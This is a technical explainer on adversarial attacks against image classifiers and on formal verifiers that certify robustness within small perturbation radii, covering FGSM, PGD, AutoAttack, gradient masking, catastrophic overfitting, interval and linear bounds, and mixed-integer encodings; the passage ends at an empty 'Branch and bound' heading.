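# Adversarial Attacks and Formal Robustness Certificates at Small Perturbation Radii

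## What an attack shows and what a proof shows

A very small change to an image, often too small for a person to notice, can make a neural network misclassify the image. The altered image is called an adversarial example, and a procedure that searches for one is called an adversarial attack. A formal verifier tries to prove mathematically that no adversarial example exists within a stated distance of a given image. Both methods are used to assess a network's robustness to small changes, and papers commonly report results from both. An attack and a proof support different conclusions, and most misreadings of robustness figures come from confusing the two.

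### Local robustness

An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, computes a score for each possible class, and labels the image with the highest-scoring class. A classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in 28-by-28 greyscale, takes 784 numbers and computes ten scores. The margin over a rival class is the correct class's score minus the rival's, so each digit has nine margins. If the classifier scores an image of an 8 at 6.1 for "8" and 4.8 for "3", the margin over "3" is 1.3. The label is right if every margin is positive and wrong if any is negative.

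The perturbation radius, ε, is the largest change allowed to any single pixel. All images within that limit form the ball around the original, or clean, image. In symbols, the condition is ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where x is the clean image, x′ is another image, and the L∞ norm measures the largest single difference between them. This ball has the shape of a cube because each pixel can change by up to ε independently of the others. Among other norms, *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (Chen and Liu, 2022) lists L2 for straight-line distance, L1 for the total change and L0 for the number of pixels changed.

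In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give one argument for a per-pixel limit. Digital images often store each pixel in 8 bits, which discards anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, and a classifier should not react to differences that the file format discards. Radii in current use start at about that size. With pixel values from 0 to 1, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses 1/255 for TinyImageNet and 2/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, both collections of small colour photographs. For MNIST, where most pixels are close to pure black or white, it uses 0.1 and 0.3.

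A network is locally robust at an image x with correct label y if it gives the correct label everywhere in the ball:

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε: the highest-scoring class at x′ is y.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, restate this as a question about a single number. Write f_k(x′) for the score of class k, and let

m(x) = the minimum of f_y(x′) − f_k(x′) over all x′ in the ball and all rivals k ≠ y.

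The network is locally robust at x if the smallest margin anywhere in the ball is positive. If that margin is negative, some image in the ball gets the wrong label.

If local robustness requires the correct label everywhere in the ball, an image that the network misclassifies is not robust at any radius, because the ball contains the clean image itself. Other definitions require only that the label stay the same across the ball, so a verifier that uses one of them can return a proof for a misclassified image. Certified accuracy therefore counts only the test images that are both correctly classified and verified.

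### Searching and proving

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" and showed that tiny, optimised changes to images fooled networks that much larger random noise often did not. Finding these changes was slow, but a year later Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs only one gradient computation per image. At a radius of 0.25, FGSM made one MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of the attacked images, while networks of that kind misclassified around 1% of clean ones.

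Gradient attacks change an image's pixels to increase the loss, a number that grows as the network's scores shift away from the correct class. The gradient of the loss indicates, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would increase the loss. FGSM changes the pixels in one step, while projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and returns to the ball whenever a step leaves it. The attacker then runs the network on the result and checks the label.

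A verifier has to account for every image in the ball. One common method calculates, layer by layer, a range guaranteed to contain every value each unit could take on those images, and ends with a lower bound on each margin. If all the lower bounds are positive, the network cannot mislabel any image in the ball.

This line of work grew quickly after *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks of perhaps 10 to 20 hidden units, but Reluplex proved properties of networks with 300, taken from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The team also tested the local robustness of one of these networks at five inputs, which were sensor readings rather than pixels, and five radii. At the first input, Reluplex found a counterexample at radius 0.05 and proved that there was none at 0.025. The critical radius of that input,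 the largest at which the label cannot change, therefore lies between 0.025 and 0.05.

### What each result establishes

Local robustness is a claim about all images in a ball around a given image, so one successful attack is enough to refute it for that image. Anyone with the network can easily check the attack by confirming that the perturbed image lies in the ball and running the network on it once to see that the label is wrong.

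Failing to find an adversarial example does not prove that none exists, as MathWorks, the company behind MATLAB, tells beginners in its tutorial *Getting Started*. The tutorial lets each pixel of a digit change by up to 0.1. At that radius an 8-bit pixel can take at least 26 values, even if it starts at pure black or white, so the ball around one 784-pixel digit contains more than 10^1100 distinct images. An attack checks only a handful of them. It uses the gradient to choose them well, but the gradient describes the network only near the current image, and following it can lead to a dead end while a misclassified image exists elsewhere in the ball. Chen and Liu describe the practical result as a cat-and-mouse game, in which many defences looked successful until someone designed an attack specifically for them.

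A proof of robustness covers every image in the ball, so it rules out every successful attack confined to the ball, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. It guarantees nothing outside the ball. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change many pixel values by far more than 8/255, so a certificate at that radius may not cover the shifted copy, even though a person would hardly see the difference. A proof for one test image also does not extend to the next. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains that network designers would ideally check the ball around every possible input, but verifiers for that global property do not scale to networks as large as those that local verifiers can handle. Designers instead check a set of test images and use the results to compare networks.

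### Verified, violated, unproven

A verifier can return three answers. In the terms used by MathWorks' *Verify Local Robustness of ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, "verified" means that the verifier has proved robustness over the ball, "violated" means that it has found a counterexample, and "unproven" means that it has done neither. Many papers instead use the terms of logic solvers, which can confuse newcomers because the desired result, UNSAT (unsatisfiable), sounds like a failure. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that the solver checks whether a counterexample exists, so UNSAT means verified and SAT means violated.

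Readers misinterpret "unproven" more often than any other answer. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki and Adibi (2026) ran two versions of the same verification method on an image of an 8, with the same network and ball. The faster version put positive lower bounds on eight of the nine margins, but its bound on the margin over "2" was −0.0355, which left the image unproven. The true worst margin could still have been positive, so the negative bound did not show that the network classified any image in the ball as a 2. The slower version, which used more constraints, raised the bound to 0.1793 and verified the image.

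A verifier is sound if it never returns "verified" when a counterexample exists. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns "verified" or "violated". Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that returns "unproven" for every input is sound. Completeness can require a lot of computation. Katz and colleagues proved that checking such properties of ReLU networks (networks whose units replace negative values with zero) is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. In practice, users set a time limit, and a complete verifier that runs out of time leaves the image unproven, as an incomplete one might.

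The meaning of "violated" also varies. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) allows for solvers that answer "violated" because their estimate of the possible outputs extends beyond the permitted region, even without an actual counterexample. The field's annual competition is stricter. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a correct proof and a correct counterexample each earn 10 points, an undecided case earns none and a wrong answer loses 150. When two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce the offending input, and the organisers run the network on it. A proof can't be checked this quickly, so a false "verified" may go unnoticed until another tool finds a counterexample.

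### The inequality

For a single image, an attack gives an upper bound on the worst margin m(x), and a verifier gives a lower bound. The attacked image is one point in the ball, so its smallest margin cannot be lower than m(x). Li, Xie and Li (2020) conclude from this in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, that an attack guaranteed to find an adversarial example whenever one exists would itself be a complete verifier.

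The same reasoning carries over to a whole test set. Take every image that the network classifies correctly and a sound verifier has verified. Each of them is locally robust, so certified accuracy cannot exceed true robust accuracy, the share of test images at which the network is in fact locally robust. Now take every locally robust image. The network labels everything in its ball correctly, and that includes whatever image the attack produced, so each of these images survives the attack. True robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed accuracy under attack, the share of images still classified correctly after the attack. Together:

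certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

All three figures must refer to the same network, test images and radius. The left-hand inequality also requires a sound verifier, and rounding errors can make a verifier unsound. The right-hand one also requires an attack that stays inside the ball.

Suppose a network classifies 95 of 100 clean images correctly. An attack at radius ε succeeds on 15 of those, leaving 80, and a verifier proves that 60 are robust.

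| Outcome | Images | Locally robust at ε? |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image already misclassified | 5 | No |
| Attack succeeds | 15 | No |
| Attack fails, verifier answers "unproven" | 20 | Unknown |
| Verifier answers "verified" | 60 | Yes |

True robust accuracy lies between 60% and 80%. The table gives no reason to prefer 70% to any other value in that range, because the 20 undecided images could all be robust or all be vulnerable. A stronger attack or a longer run of the verifier can narrow the range. If an attack breaks 6 of the 20, the upper limit falls to 74%. If the verifier then proves another 9 robust, the lower limit rises to 69%, leaving 5 images undecided. The verifier can also lower the upper limit by finding counterexamples. If the two limits meet, the true value is known exactly.

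Published ranges can be wide. On one MNIST network, Maleki and Adibi certified 22% of the images with their more compute-intensive verifier alone, against an upper limit of 48%. Running a less intensive verifier first raised the certified share to 36% without changing the network. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) reports a wider range in text classification, where the permitted changes replace words with synonyms. For a conventionally trained Mamba network, the verifier certified 0% of documents while attacks left accuracy at about 50%, so the true figure could be anywhere in between.

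## How gradient-sign attacks search for a misclassified input

A weak attack gives too high an upper bound on true robust accuracy, by an amount that depends on how the attack chooses the few perturbed images it tests. Most attacks in use are derived from FGSM, which treats the loss as linear inside the perturbation ball.

### FGSM

Write L(x) for the loss at image x and g for its gradient, which has one entry per pixel. If the loss were linear, changing the pixels by δ₁, …, δₙ would change it by

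g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

The attacker wants the largest possible sum with no δᵢ bigger than ε in either direction. Because the limit applies to each pixel separately, the attacker can maximise each term on its own, brightening the pixel by ε if its gradient entry is positive and darkening it by ε if the entry is negative. This gives the FGSM formula,

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x)),

which raises the linearised loss by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). No image in the ball can raise it further.

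A gradient-sign attack changes each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss, and these small effects add up across the image. In an image of 784 pixels whose gradient entries have an average absolute value of 0.05, changing every pixel by 0.1 in this way adds 0.1 × 0.05 × 784 ≈ 3.9 to the linearised loss. The effects of random changes of the same size mostly cancel out.

Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM is exact for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes. It finds the image in the ball with the highest loss, so if the attack fails, the clean image is locally robust. Their classifier for distinguishing 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of clean digits and 99% of attacked ones at radius 0.25.

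A ReLU network is linear only within separate regions of the input space, so the gradient at a clean image describes the network only in that image's region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the straight line from clean images to their FGSM versions and found that it crossed many of these regions, typically more than a line in a random direction did.

FGSM also tests only one image. That image usually lies at a corner of the ball, because FGSM changes every pixel by exactly ε unless the pixel's gradient is zero or the change would take it past pure black or white. The network can classify this image correctly and still misclassify others in the ball's interior.

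For the same reason, FGSM's success does not always increase with ε. Suppose a network mislabels the images between 0.12 and 0.18 along the FGSM direction and labels the rest of that line correctly. FGSM succeeds at radius 0.15 and fails at 0.20, although the larger ball contains the adversarial example from the smaller one. The true share of vulnerable images cannot fall as the radius grows, so if accuracy under FGSM rises at a larger radius, the attack must be missing adversarial examples there.

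### PGD

PGD recomputes the gradient as it goes. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, each step is

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇L(x⁽ᵗ⁾)) ),

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, returns the image to the ball. For the L∞ norm, projecting just means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. Take a pixel that starts at 0.50, with ε = 0.10 and α = 0.04. A random start might put it at 0.53. Two upward steps take it to 0.57 and then 0.61, which the projection clips to 0.60. If the gradient then changes sign, the next step takes it down to 0.56. PGD can therefore reach the interior of the ball as well as its corners.

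The loss usually has many local maxima in the ball, and the one PGD reaches depends on its starting point. Attackers therefore often run PGD from several random starts and count the attack as successful if any run finds a misclassified input. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The maxima it reached were far apart but had nearly the same loss. The team conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find maxima with much higher loss.

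This has held up fairly well for the team's own networks. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) lowered the accuracy of Mądry's CIFAR-10 network at radius 8/255 from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. On many other networks, PGD's result depended heavily on its settings.

Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size the loss soon levels off, so a high step count does not make an attack strong. Their version of projected gradient descent, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of 2ε and checks progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved, it halves the step size and resumes from the highest-loss image found so far.

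Changing the loss lowered accuracy more than switching from fixed-step PGD to Auto-PGD. Across 43 networks, the best fixed-step PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84% with the usual cross-entropy loss. Auto-PGD lowered this to 54.00% with the same loss and to 48.53% with a new loss.

Cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. It fails as a loss for the attack when the network is extremely confident. For example, the image from the previous section has scores of 6.1 for "8" and 4.8 for "3". Multiplying all the network's scores by 100 leaves every label the same, but the probability of "3" drops below 10^−56, which is too small for 32-bit arithmetic. The computer then rounds p to 1 and the gradient to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow.

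Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores:

DLR = −(correct score − best rival score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

If the third-highest score is 2.1, DLR is −1.3/4.0 = −0.325, and multiplying the scores by 100 leaves it unchanged. However, DLR does not always produce the strongest attacks. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that no single loss was reliable on its own and that switching between losses during a run produced stronger attacks.

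### Momentum

The momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM), which Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, follows a running total of past gradients instead of the latest one alone:

v⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = μ · v⁽ᵗ⁾ + ∇L(x⁽ᵗ⁾) / ‖∇L(x⁽ᵗ⁾)‖₁

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(v⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾).

The factor μ controls how quickly old gradients fade, and μ = 0 gives the ordinary iterative attack. Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm keeps one unusually large gradient from dominating the total. With T steps of size ε/T, the image cannot leave the ε-ball.

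Momentum mainly helps when the attacker cannot see the network's weights. Dong and colleagues made adversarial examples for one image classifier, Inception v3, and tried them on another, Inception v4. FGSM's examples fooled Inception v4 28.2% of the time, compared with 22.8% for the ordinary iterative attack and 48.8% for MI-FGSM, which adds momentum. On Inception v3 itself, both iterative attacks succeeded every time, while FGSM succeeded 72.3% of the time. This advantage matters less in robustness evaluations, which normally give the attacker full access to the network, but Auto-PGD also includes a momentum term.

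### Targeted runs and AutoAttack

An untargeted attack raises the loss without aiming for a particular wrong label. A targeted attack picks one rival class and tries to make the correct class's margin over it negative. With ten classes, nine targeted runs cover all nine margins that a verifier would have to bound. On one CIFAR-10 network, Croce and Hein's untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 48.41%, and the targeted version reduced it to 35.93%. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues had earlier used a multi-target attack to reduce the accuracy of Mądry's MNIST network to 88.36% at radius 0.3 (*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, 2019).

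Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which has fixed settings so that users cannot weaken it by poor tuning:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, untargeted.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted form of DLR, run against the nine highest-scoring rivals.
- FAB (fast adaptive boundary), also targeted, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error.
- Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses the network's scores but no gradients.

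An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The table gives the accuracy of five networks after each attack, in percent. The radius is 0.3 for MNIST and either 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031 for CIFAR-10.

| Network | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
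| CIFAR-10 network A | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| CIFAR-10 network B | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 network C | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Mądry, MNIST | 98.53 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |

Network B had no robustness, but an evaluation with cross-entropy alone would have made it look very robust. FAB did not find a misclassified input for any image on network C. On the nine MNIST networks in the study, no gradient-based attack did better than Square Attack.

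Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from published defences. For 48 of them, it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the difference exceeded 10 percentage points. They recommended it as a minimum test rather than a final one. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of Mądry's MNIST network to 88.50%, slightly above the 88.36% that Gowal and colleagues had already reached. On another MNIST network, AutoAttack left an accuracy of 93.96% and a verifier had certified 93.32%, so the remaining uncertainty was small.

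### The standard evaluation in 2026

AutoAttack is still the standard attack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the tool used by RobustBench, the field's reference leaderboard. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 networks on that leaderboard at radius 8/255. Researchers still use PGD for quick checks during training.

Results from PGD and AutoAttack are not interchangeable, because the two attacks can rank the same networks differently. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) compares networks from several training methods that use little compute. Under 50-step PGD, LIET scored highest with 55.97%, and Pan's own method scored 54.63%. Under AutoAttack, Pan's method scored highest with 50.45%, and LIET scored 49.99%.

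Some papers also run a reduced AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, uses 40 steps instead of 100, and tests a quarter of the images. The resulting accuracies are about 0.5% above those on the leaderboard, which is enough to change the order of closely ranked networks.

AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, so a complete evaluation also needs adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. A widely used checklist, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises, calls for them.

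### Gradient masking

A network masks its gradients when they give an attack no useful direction even though adversarial examples exist. The over-confident network with rounded-off gradients is one case. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied defences whose design causes the problem, and distinguished three causes:

- **Shattered gradients:** the defence includes a step with no usable derivative, such as a filter that cleans up the image before classification. The attacker runs the real filter but computes the gradient as if the filter left the image unchanged. This works because the filter's output is close to its input.
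- **Stochastic gradients:** the defence changes the image or network at random, so any single gradient is unreliable. The attacker averages over many random draws.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients:** the defence runs a long chain of computations, along which the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables to avoid differentiating through the chain.

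"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from the machine learning conference ICLR 2018 that claimed robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. Mądry's adversarial training, also among the nine, showed no sign of masking and kept 47% accuracy under attack.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

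- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Attacks without access to the gradients do better than attacks with it.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger radius does not increase the attack's success.

Network B in the table shows the second sign, since Square Attack left accuracy at 35.82% while Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left it at 89.48%. The last sign is stronger evidence of gradient masking when the attack is PGD than when it is FGSM, because FGSM tests only one image and can do worse at a larger radius for that reason alone. A network that shows none of the signs may still mask its gradients.

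### Catastrophic overfitting

Gradient masking can also arise unintentionally during training. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, is slow with PGD because every step needs another gradient, so researchers have long tried to use FGSM instead. The resulting networks often resisted only FGSM. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. Partway through training, accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to about zero while the network still resists FGSM.

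They trained CIFAR-10 networks at radius 8/255 and tested them with 50-step PGD from ten random starts:

| FGSM variant used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Start at the clean image, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, with training stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| Random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
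| Random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

The two variants that scored zero both push pixels to the edge of the ball. FGSM changes nearly every pixel by exactly ε when it starts at the clean image, and a step of 16/255 reaches the edge from any starting point. Wong and colleagues suggest that the network learns to resist only these extreme changes. In support, they found that PGD more often changed pixels by intermediate amounts on a collapsed network than on a robust one, finding errors inside the ball at points FGSM does not test.

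Random starts make collapse less likely, but *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that it still happened occasionally, and concluded that random starts help mainly by letting the network recover.

The radius at which training collapses depends on the network, the dataset and the training method. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) trained a standard 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM. It collapsed about halfway through 30 epochs (passes through the training data) at 8/255, and by the third epoch at 24/255. N-FGSM, which adds stronger random noise before the step, avoids collapse up to larger radii. In a longer training run on a 7-layer network, its average accuracy under AutoAttack was 37.76% at 8/255, 7.13% at 16/255 with large differences between runs, and 0.23% at 24/255. A 5-layer network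 did not collapse at 24/255, and the 18-layer network did not collapse on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, at radii up to 12/255.

De Palma and colleagues then tried to prevent collapse with certified training, which trains on an upper bound of the worst-case loss. Their bound came from interval bound propagation (IBP), the layer-by-layer calculation of ranges that simple verifiers use. One method, MTL-IBP, takes a weighted average of the two losses:

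(1 − w) · loss on the attacked image + w · IBP bound.

A second method, Exp-IBP, averages the logarithms of the losses instead. A third, ForwAbs, adds an estimate of the ranges' width that takes less computation. When the ranges are narrow, the network's scores cannot change much anywhere in the ball, so there is less room for errors that FGSM would miss.

All three prevented collapse under plain FGSM on CIFAR-10, at both 8/255 and 24/255. Combined with N-FGSM at 24/255, they also gave higher accuracy under AutoAttack than five-step PGD training, in less time. However, they lowered clean accuracy, and settings tuned for 24/255 gave much lower accuracy under attack at 12/255. Results were worse on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. In the longer training run at 24/255 on that dataset, IBP alone reached 3.78%, compared with 6.15% for ten-step PGD training. On SVHN at 12/255, MTL-IBP caused collapses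 that did not occur with N-FGSM alone.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares catastrophic overfitting to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that a network has learned to associate with a label. On this account, the network learns to recognise the FGSM perturbation itself and stops relying on the picture.

Pan saved a network's weights at short intervals during FGSM training at 8/255. Within 100 training batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%, so a short PGD run would not have revealed the drop either. A running average of the weights stayed robust throughout.

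Pan resets the weights to that average whenever accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images drops more than 8 points below its best. Pan tested this on a stronger FGSM-based method. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the resets and none of four collapsed with them, although Pan calculates that zero collapses in four runs is compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%. The remedy does not work for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually degrades too. It also depends on ten-step PGD detecting the collapse. In one collapsed run, accuracy under that attack stayed high on the held-out images while robustness on the test set disappeared.

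## How verifiers prove that no misclassified input exists

A modern verifier combines an attack with a proof method. It first runs a quick attack on the clean image and stops if that produces a counterexample. If not, it calculates bounds on every unit in the network and uses them to calculate a lower bound on each margin. If any margin's lower bound is negative, the verifier splits the problem into cases and bounds each case separately until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

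A network with two pixels is enough to show the calculations. Its two hidden units receive

h₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 1 and h₂ = x₁ − x₂,

and the margin over the only rival class is

m = 0.25 − ReLU(h₁) − ReLU(h₂),

where ReLU(h) equals h if h is positive and 0 otherwise. Both pixels of the clean image are 0.5, which gives a margin of 0.25, and the perturbation radius is 0.1. The lowest margin anywhere in the ball is 0.05, so the network is locally robust and the right answer is "verified".

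### The attack stage

The verifier runs an attack first because a single misclassified image is enough to disprove robustness. Without an attack, it could spend its whole time limit trying to prove something false. If the attack finds no misclassified image, the proof does not use that result.

Verifiers differ in how much computation they use to search for a misclassified input before attempting a proof. MN-BaB, the verifier from Ferrari, Müller and colleagues' *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022), uses a strong attack. It runs targeted PGD toward each incorrect class with two different losses, using five restarts of 50 steps for each loss. With nine incorrect classes, that is up to 4,500 gradient steps on one image before the proof begins.

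In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) start the OVAL verification framework with only ten PGD steps from one random point in the ball. If these steps find no misclassified input, OVAL begins the proof and repeatedly runs 500-step MI-FGSM, the momentum attack, alongside it. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022) also used OVAL in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, to test networks trained with a method called IBP-R. They ran MI-FGSM many times on each image with different settings, so that one badly chosen step size would not decide the outcome.

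Even so, many queries end without a counterexample or a proof. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban tested OVAL on queries that let only some of an image's input values change. They used three CIFAR-10 images, a network of about 230,000 ReLUs and 60 seconds per query. OVAL ran for about seven hours per image, found no counterexamples and left an average of 731 input values per image undecided. When the queries also let the undecided values change, OVAL found counterexamples for an average of 467 values per image. These queries covered more perturbed images, and probably more misclassified ones, which makes it easier for an attack to find one.

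### Interval bounds

The cheapest way to bound the units is interval bound propagation (IBP), which calculates a range for each unit from the ranges of its inputs. Suppose input j of a linear layer has a range with midpoint cⱼ and half-width rⱼ. With weights Wᵢⱼ and bias bᵢ, unit i must lie between

bᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼcⱼ − Σⱼ |Wᵢⱼ|rⱼ and bᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼcⱼ + Σⱼ |Wᵢⱼ|rⱼ.

The first two terms give the unit's value when every input is at its midpoint. The last sum adds up the largest change each input can make to that value. In the first layer, every half-width is ε, and the sum has the same form as the one that FGSM maximises for the linearised loss.

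A ReLU turns a range from l to u into a range from max(l, 0) to max(u, 0), which the next layer takes as its input. There are three cases:

- If l ≥ 0, the ReLU passes its input on unchanged everywhere in the ball.
- If u ≤ 0, it outputs zero everywhere in the ball.
- If l < 0 < u, it is unstable, and the verifier cannot replace it with one linear function.

In the example, each pixel ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, so h₁ and h₂ both range from −0.2 to 0.2. Both ReLUs are unstable, with outputs between 0 and 0.2. The margin is therefore at least 0.25 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.15. Because this bound is negative, it does not prove that the image is robust.

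The ranges for h₁ and h₂ are exact. As Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) point out in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, no method can improve on interval bounds in the first layer, because the pixels vary independently. The error comes from combining the two ranges. h₁ reaches 0.2 only if both pixels are 0.6, while h₂ reaches 0.2 only if x₁ is 0.6 and x₂ is 0.4. No image in the ball meets both conditions, but interval bounds do not record which pixel values produced each extreme. In a deep network, such errors build up from layer to layer.

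### Linear bounds

Methods of the CROWN family keep track of the pixels by bounding each unit with linear functions instead of fixed numbers. For an unstable ReLU whose input h ranges from l to u,

αh ≤ ReLU(h) ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper bound is the line that joins the ReLU's values at l and u, and the lower bound is a line through the origin with slope α.

The verifier starts from the margin and works backwards through the network, replacing each ReLU with one of its two lines. To obtain a lower bound on the margin, it uses the lower line where the ReLU's output has a positive coefficient and the upper line where the coefficient is negative. At the end, it has a linear function of the pixels, a·x + c, that is never greater than the margin. Its minimum over the ball around the clean image x₀ is

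a·x₀ + c − ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|).

In the example, both ReLUs have negative coefficients, so the verifier uses the upper lines, 0.5h₁ + 0.1 and 0.5h₂ + 0.1. Substituting them gives

m ≥ 0.25 − (0.5h₁ + 0.1) − (0.5h₂ + 0.1) = 0.55 − x₁.

The second pixel has cancelled out, which could not happen with interval bounds. The lowest value, at x₁ = 0.6, is −0.05. This is better than −0.15 but still not a proof.

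A verifier needs the bounds l and u for every ReLU before it can draw the lines. It can take them from interval bounds or, with more computation, repeat the backward calculation for every unit in every layer. The α-CROWN method also adjusts the slopes of the lower lines by gradient ascent to raise the final bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the proof is sound whenever the verifier stops adjusting. This would not help in the example, because the bound there uses only upper lines.

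The bound also gives a possible counterexample. Ferrari and colleagues find the image that minimises a·x + c by brightening each pixel with a negative coefficient by ε and darkening the others by ε. This resembles an FGSM step, with the coefficients of the relaxed margin in place of the loss gradient. They then run the real network on that image, and the query ends if the label is wrong. In the example, the candidate is x₁ = 0.6, x₂ = 0.4, where the true margin is 0.05. The lowest margin in the ball therefore lies between −0.05 and 0.05.

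Treating each ReLU separately limits how tight a method's bounds can be. In the example, ReLU(h₁) + ReLU(h₂) never exceeds 0.2 in the ball, but no constraint on a single ReLU implies this. A verifier that had this constraint would immediately obtain m ≥ 0.05. MN-BaB generates constraints on groups of ReLUs. These constraints take longer to compute but often make the bounds much tighter.

### The mixed-integer encoding

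It is also possible to describe an unstable ReLU exactly. Tjeng and colleagues add a variable a that can only be 0 or 1, and describe the output y = ReLU(h) with four inequalities:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ h, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ h − l(1 − a).

The first and third inequalities force y to be 0 when a = 0, and the second and fourth force y to equal h when a = 1. Stable ReLUs are already linear, so they don't need this variable. Together with the linear layers and the limits on each pixel, these constraints make the query a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem for which commercial solvers exist. The solver either finds an image in the ball with a negative margin or proves that there is none.

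If the variable a can take any value between 0 and 1, the inequalities instead describe a triangle around the ReLU's graph. The triangle's upper edge is the upper line that CROWN uses. Solvers start with this easier, relaxed problem, then set individual variables to 0 or 1 until they have an exact answer.

The encoding works much better with tight values of l and u. Tjeng and colleagues measured this on an MNIST network at radius 0.1, where their verifier needed an average of 3.5 seconds per image:

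- When they calculated the ranges for all possible images instead of those in the ball, the average rose to 58 seconds.
- When they replaced l and u with a symmetric range from −M to M, where M is the larger of −l and u, it rose to 4,598 seconds, and 3% of the images reached the time limit.

The complete version was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex, the verifier of Katz and colleagues, at finding the smallest perturbation that changes a digit's label to a chosen one.

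### Branch and bound

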